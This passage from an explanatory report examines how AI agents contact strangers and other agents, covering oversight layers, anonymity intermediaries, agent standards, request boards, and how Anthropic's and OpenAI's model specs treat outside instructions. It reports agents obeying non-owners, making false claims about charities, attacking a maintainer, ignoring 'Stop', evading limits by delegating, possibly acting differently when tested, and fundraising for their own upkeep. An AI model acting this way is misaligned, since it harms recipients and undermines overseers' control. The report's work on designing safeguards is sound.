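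Unlike the other proposals, oversight layers are useful even if hardly anyone else adopts them. An oversight layer detects actions that need attention and lets a person or a trusted program reject them. The AI Village's "request outreach approval" tool is a simple example. A layer that also recorded each approval would show that Nora, or somebody, had agreed to a particular message, which her credential does not show. However, the sender's side has to install the layer, and the people most likely to bother recipients are also likely to leave it out.

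### Privacy, anonymity and a way to stop the sender

If every agent had to reveal whom it acts for, people would lose privacy they now take for granted. Nora can ring a clinic and ask about a treatment without giving her name, and she may want her agent to do the same. Chan and colleagues point out that less anonymity could threaten people's safety, deter whistleblowers and discourage the expression of new ideas. A log of which services an agent uses would also help an attacker decide whom to target and where to plant instructions.

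Full anonymity is hard on recipients. Scott Shambaugh, for example, could not tell who had deployed the agent that attacked him. Chan and colleagues distinguish linking an identity to an agent from publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. It could also confirm that a real person is responsible without naming them. Jones's standard similarly lets a credential refer to an anonymous or pseudonymous user.

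Someone who receives an annoying message needs a way to stop the messages more than they need the sender's name. A pseudonym that stays the same between visits would be enough, if the intermediary passed refusals on to someone who could act on them. The clinic could block Nora's agent without learning who she is. If her agent used a different pseudonym for each recipient, two clinics couldn't combine what they knew about her, but they also couldn't tell that the same agent had written to a thousand others. Only the intermediary could count the agent's messages across recipients, so it would have to enforce any overall limit.

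This gives the intermediary a great deal of power, because it would know whom each agent had contacted and would have to judge which complaints justify revealing a name. Someone could make a false accusation to unmask a critic. Chan and colleagues leave open the rules for requests to reveal a name. A reasonable starting point would be for the intermediary to pass on refusals automatically, but to require a court order or something close to it before releasing a name. Shambaugh would wait longer for an answer, but people couldn't unmask whistleblowers just by filing a complaint.

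### What counts as a standard in late 2026

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A draft can list "Standards Track" as its intended status, but this is only what its authors hope for. Even if an IETF working group adopts the draft, it must still be reviewed and approved before it becomes a standard.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
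|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Naming a user and the agents acting for them | IETF standards-track document since January 2020 |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed web requests | In development by an IETF working group |
| Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains | Preserving and checking a chain across several agents | Individual draft of June 2026, due to expire on 17 December |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | A consistent way to name agents in different OAuth credentials | Individual draft of April 2026, due to expire on 1 November |
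| A2A version 1.0 | Finding agents, sending messages and tracking tasks | Specification frozen in March 2026, under the Linux Foundation |

Both individual drafts respond to gaps in the 2020 standard. McGuinness (2026) writes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications don't represent delegated agents consistently. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits a nested list of agents but has no common rules for building, preserving or checking one. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and still be unable to read each other's lists.

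Prasad and colleagues would let the parties choose how much of a chain each recipient sees. A hotel might see every agent, some of them, or only the booking agent. In the stricter versions, each agent also signs its own step, so a later investigator can check what happened without having to trust the authorisation server's records. This seems a sensible way to reconcile privacy with accountability, though the hotel can't base a decision on agents it can't see. The draft does not cover the safety of the message itself, and it lists "Receiver Acceptance and Unsolicited Victim Mitigation" as future work.

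A2A is further along. In August 2026 it moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also manages MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. Programmers can build on version 1.0 without expecting it to expire, and they know which meetings will decide on changes. Those meetings would be a good place to propose a standard way for an agent to refuse all further contact.

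### A public place to post requests

Agents would have less reason to write to each other one by one if they could post what they need publicly. The idea is as old as KQML, in which an agent could tell a go-between, called a facilitator, what it was able to answer, and another agent could ask the facilitator to recommend someone or pass on its question. A2A expects agents to find each other's cards through catalogues, among other ways, but Ghumare notes that it has no standard registry. A catalogue also lists what agents offer, so Nora's assistant would still have to write to each promising one. On a notice board, it could post "room in Lisbon, 3 to 5 March, under €100" and wait for hotels to reply.

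Suppose 1,000 agents each need one thing a day and write to 20 others to get it. They send 20,000 messages a day, each of which may start a model at the recipient's expense. If they post their requests on a board instead, there are 1,000 posts a day. Agents can search these by category without running a model, and a post closes once someone meets the request. If an average of three agents read each post closely before it closes, there are 3,000 readings instead of 20,000, all by agents that were looking for work.

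The iLands agents could also have learned about demand from a board, using far fewer resources than email took. If people with $20 research jobs posted them, an agent could count the posts before it spent anything on research. An empty board would suggest, without any emails, that few people wanted to buy. PawLogic could run such a board for people outside the platform, who would then hear from agents only after asking for something.

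Some requests shouldn't be posted publicly. A company looking for a new supplier may not want its current one to know, and Nora's inquiry to a clinic about a treatment is private. A board also doesn't help a seller who believes a customer has a problem the customer hasn't noticed, which is the best argument for cold email. Sellers who find no requests to answer on the board would still be tempted to write to people directly, so the board would have to be combined with limits on direct contact.

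Boards also attract clutter, as ClawPrint and Microsoft's agent forum did. A board for requests would need a cap on the total number of replies from all agents to each post, and a field for specifying who may answer. GitHub's list of open issues is already a board for requests, and MJ Rathbun was able to take on a task there that was meant for human beginners.

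## What AI developers tell their models about strangers and other agents

A hotel can write on its A2A card that it doesn't want sales pitches, but the sender's model may ignore the request. AI developers try to influence what a model does in such cases by describing how it should behave and training it to match. Developers around the world have begun to publish these descriptions, usually called model specs, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026).

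Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI's latest Model Spec dates from 29 October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the new version's rules about whose instructions count are essentially unchanged from its predecessor's. The October 2025 version is therefore still a fair guide to those rules, though OpenAI has since changed some of the others.

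### Whose instructions count

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Its chapter *Understanding Principals* lists three kinds: Anthropic, those who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, but it doesn't work for them. An outside agent that writes to Claude is normally a third party.

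OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Text that reaches a model through a tool, such as an incoming email, has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction in it as information.

Both documents thus imply that a model should treat a message from another agent as information to weigh, not an order to follow. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested often broke this rule when they carried out requests from researchers who weren't their owners.

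A principal can make exceptions, sometimes without saying so. When a programmer asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow relevant instructions in the project's files, because the programmer would want that. But the agent should not follow an instruction in those files to email somebody's passwords to a stranger.

### An unknown agent asks for Nora's free hours

Suppose an agent that Nora's assistant has never dealt with asks for her free hours next week and wants a copy of the answer sent to a third agent. The assistant has no duty to comply. It has learned only that somebody claims to want Nora's free hours, and what it should do about that depends on what she has asked for. A reasonable application of the two documents would be:

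| What Nora has told her assistant | Her free hours | The copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a meeting | Decline, or ask her | Don't send it |
| To arrange a meeting with a supplier, and this is the supplier's agent | Offer two or three times | Ask her first |
| To give her free hours to anyone who asks | Send them | Ask her first |

In the second case, Nora has implicitly agreed to reveal some free times, since nobody can arrange a meeting without them. But the supplier doesn't need to see her whole week's schedule. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI warned models to be careful when the other party asks for information that the task doesn't require.

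The assistant should also keep Nora's reasons private. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation. Nora's assistant can likewise offer Tuesday at 2 without explaining that she will be at the hospital on Wednesday.

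The copy is riskier because permission to deal with one agent doesn't extend to another, and the assistant doesn't know who runs the third agent. The copy could also be an unsolicited message. If the request includes a claim that Nora has already approved the copy, the assistant should check that with her too.

Claude can refuse such a request without giving a reason, but it shouldn't pretend that Nora is busy all week. Askell and colleagues want Claude to basically never lie to anyone it deals with, even to be polite.

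### Why a recipient's "Stop" is not an order either

The same distinction creates a problem for recipients, who depend on how considerate a model is toward people who can't give it orders. When Guido van Rossum answered the AI Village's agents with "Stop", he wasn't their principal, so they had no duty to obey him. A considerate model would stop anyway, because the reply shows what he wants.

Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive itself or others, which gives strangers and other agents some protection. A rule against only deliberate lies might not have prevented the Village agents' false claims about charities, since the agents stated no intention to deceive.

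OpenAI dealt with contact more directly in its 2025 rules. It listed sending emails among the side effects that a model should minimize, and told models to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users. If a user was having trouble with a colleague, the model could suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to contact a company's employees about a partnership asks for their email addresses, home addresses and other personal details. In the bad response, the model generates possible email addresses and tests which ones bounce. The good response withholds the private details but still helps the user approach the company, so OpenAI objected to the invasion of privacy rather than to unsolicited contact.

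Under the new version, models should also consider the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance is closer to what Jeff Sebo needed, if a model can work out what the norms are.

### When to ask first

In 2025 OpenAI required a model and its user to share an understanding of the model's "scope of autonomy", which covered the steps it could take on its own, how much it could spend and when it had to stop and ask. Any sub-agents had to keep to the same limits and obey a request to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the new version of these rules adds that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent that may not email strangers shouldn't get another agent to do it.

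Neither company wants a model to ask permission for everything. OpenAI warned that users who must confirm trivial steps may start approving every request automatically. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying, though they also don't want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. These two principles don't make clear whether Claude should ask before sending a cold email, which can't be unsent but takes half a minute of a stranger's time, hardly a severe harm.

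A good compromise would be for the agent to ask its principal once, before sending the first email, and show the list of recipients. Nora could then notice that her assistant was about to write to 200 hotels.

### Numbers, silence and goodbyes

These principles don't determine how many strangers an agent may contact for one goal. OpenAI's 2025 rules suggested recording the agreed scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. The form had no field for the number of recipients, although a user could have entered a limit in the space for other details. A cost limit is a poor substitute because emails are cheap. At the 5 cents per email assumed for iLands, a $5 budget would pay for 100 emails.

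It is also unclear whether silence counts as a refusal. A recipient who doesn't answer the first email may have rejected it or never seen it, and the agent can't tell which. A model that disturbs people as little as possible would write once and stop, while one that does what a salesperson wants would probably follow up, since salespeople usually do.

The 2025 rules came closer to settling when a polite exchange should end. OpenAI pointed out that even generating text can use up a user's time and money, which is a reason not to answer a thank-you after a meeting is booked. It also required every scope to include a time when the model must stop. But in its example of booking a business trip to London, that limit was 24 hours, which would be long enough for the 162 messages that the two scheduling agents exchanged.

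### Whether models follow the rules

Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI also admits that the models people currently use don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, as Cornelißen notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave. It generated prompts to target particular statements, used models to judge the answers, and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. In one test, GPT-4.1 failed to be "rationally optimistic" because it made unrealistic guarantees. A model could pass that test and still email strangers unasked, since the test covers only its answer to a prompt.

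The agents in Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiments and Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench could message others, and the results are relevant to how agents treat requests from outsiders. But neither study, nor *SpecEval*, measured how often a model contacts strangers uninvited or whether it stops when they object. The AI Village provides some evidence about both, but Sage ran it as a public demonstration, without the repeated trials needed to estimate a rate.

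Researchers could measure this without bothering real people by giving a model an email tool, a goal such as finding ten customers, and a few hundred invented people with working inboxes. They would count how many people the model wrote to, how often it followed up after silence, and what it did after a refusal. Repeating the test with an instruction to be persistent would show how easily an operator can override the model's training.

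A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI now tells models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. If models comply, test results should better predict what they do with real inboxes.

### Training the model or instructing the agent

A norm trained into a model stays with it wherever it is deployed. Tenner sent email from its own server, so no email platform could restrain it, and MJ Rathbun's operator barely supervised the agent. Good norms in the underlying models might have helped in both cases. They would also have been in place from the first message, whereas Sage changed its agents' prompt only after people complained. But MJ Rathbun's operator switched the agent between models from several companies, so all of those models would have needed the same norms.

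Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can fail in unforeseen situations, but they make exceptions where mistakes would do serious harm or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. One unwanted email does little harm, but Sage found that its agents often overestimated what a message was worth to the recipient. By Anthropic's own reasoning, such poor judgement is a good argument for training agents to follow a firm rule, such as getting a person's approval before writing to a stranger.

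A firm rule would not suit everyone, though. Matplotlib bans contributions from agents, curl depends on reports of security flaws that people find with AI, and Jay is content with a single email from an agent that says it is one. A model trained to satisfy Matplotlib would be too cautious for Jay. An operator whose agent works in one community can tell it the local rules, and can correct them the same day if they are wrong.

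Operators can also tell a model to ignore what it learned in training. In the 2025 version, minimizing side effects was a root-level principle, which neither developers nor users could override. The new version makes it a user-level principle, so both can now explicitly override it, even where it would have kept an agent from sending a thousand cold emails. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

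The 2025 rules also barred models from pursuing self-preservation or gathering computing resources as goals of their own. This might stop a model from deciding on its own to raise money for its survival. It would be much less effective at preventing such fundraising on a platform like iLands, where an owner can tell an agent to earn enough to cover its costs, because the money then serves an assigned goal.

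Developers can also add safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that have their own computers and work towards goals their users set. Users write rules about what these agents may do alone, and a separate check takes place before the agents act. Such a check can catch mistakes that training failed to prevent, but strangers the agents might contact have no say in the users' rules.

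Training is also poorly suited to Jeff Sebo's problem of forty agents with the same idea. If all forty were copies of one model, its developer could train the model so that each copy emails him with a probability of one in forty. Sebo would then get one email on average, but there would be a 36% chance of his getting none and a 26% chance of his getting at least two. Each copy would also need the total number of copies to set its probability, whereas a platform could enforce a limit per recipient just by counting emails.
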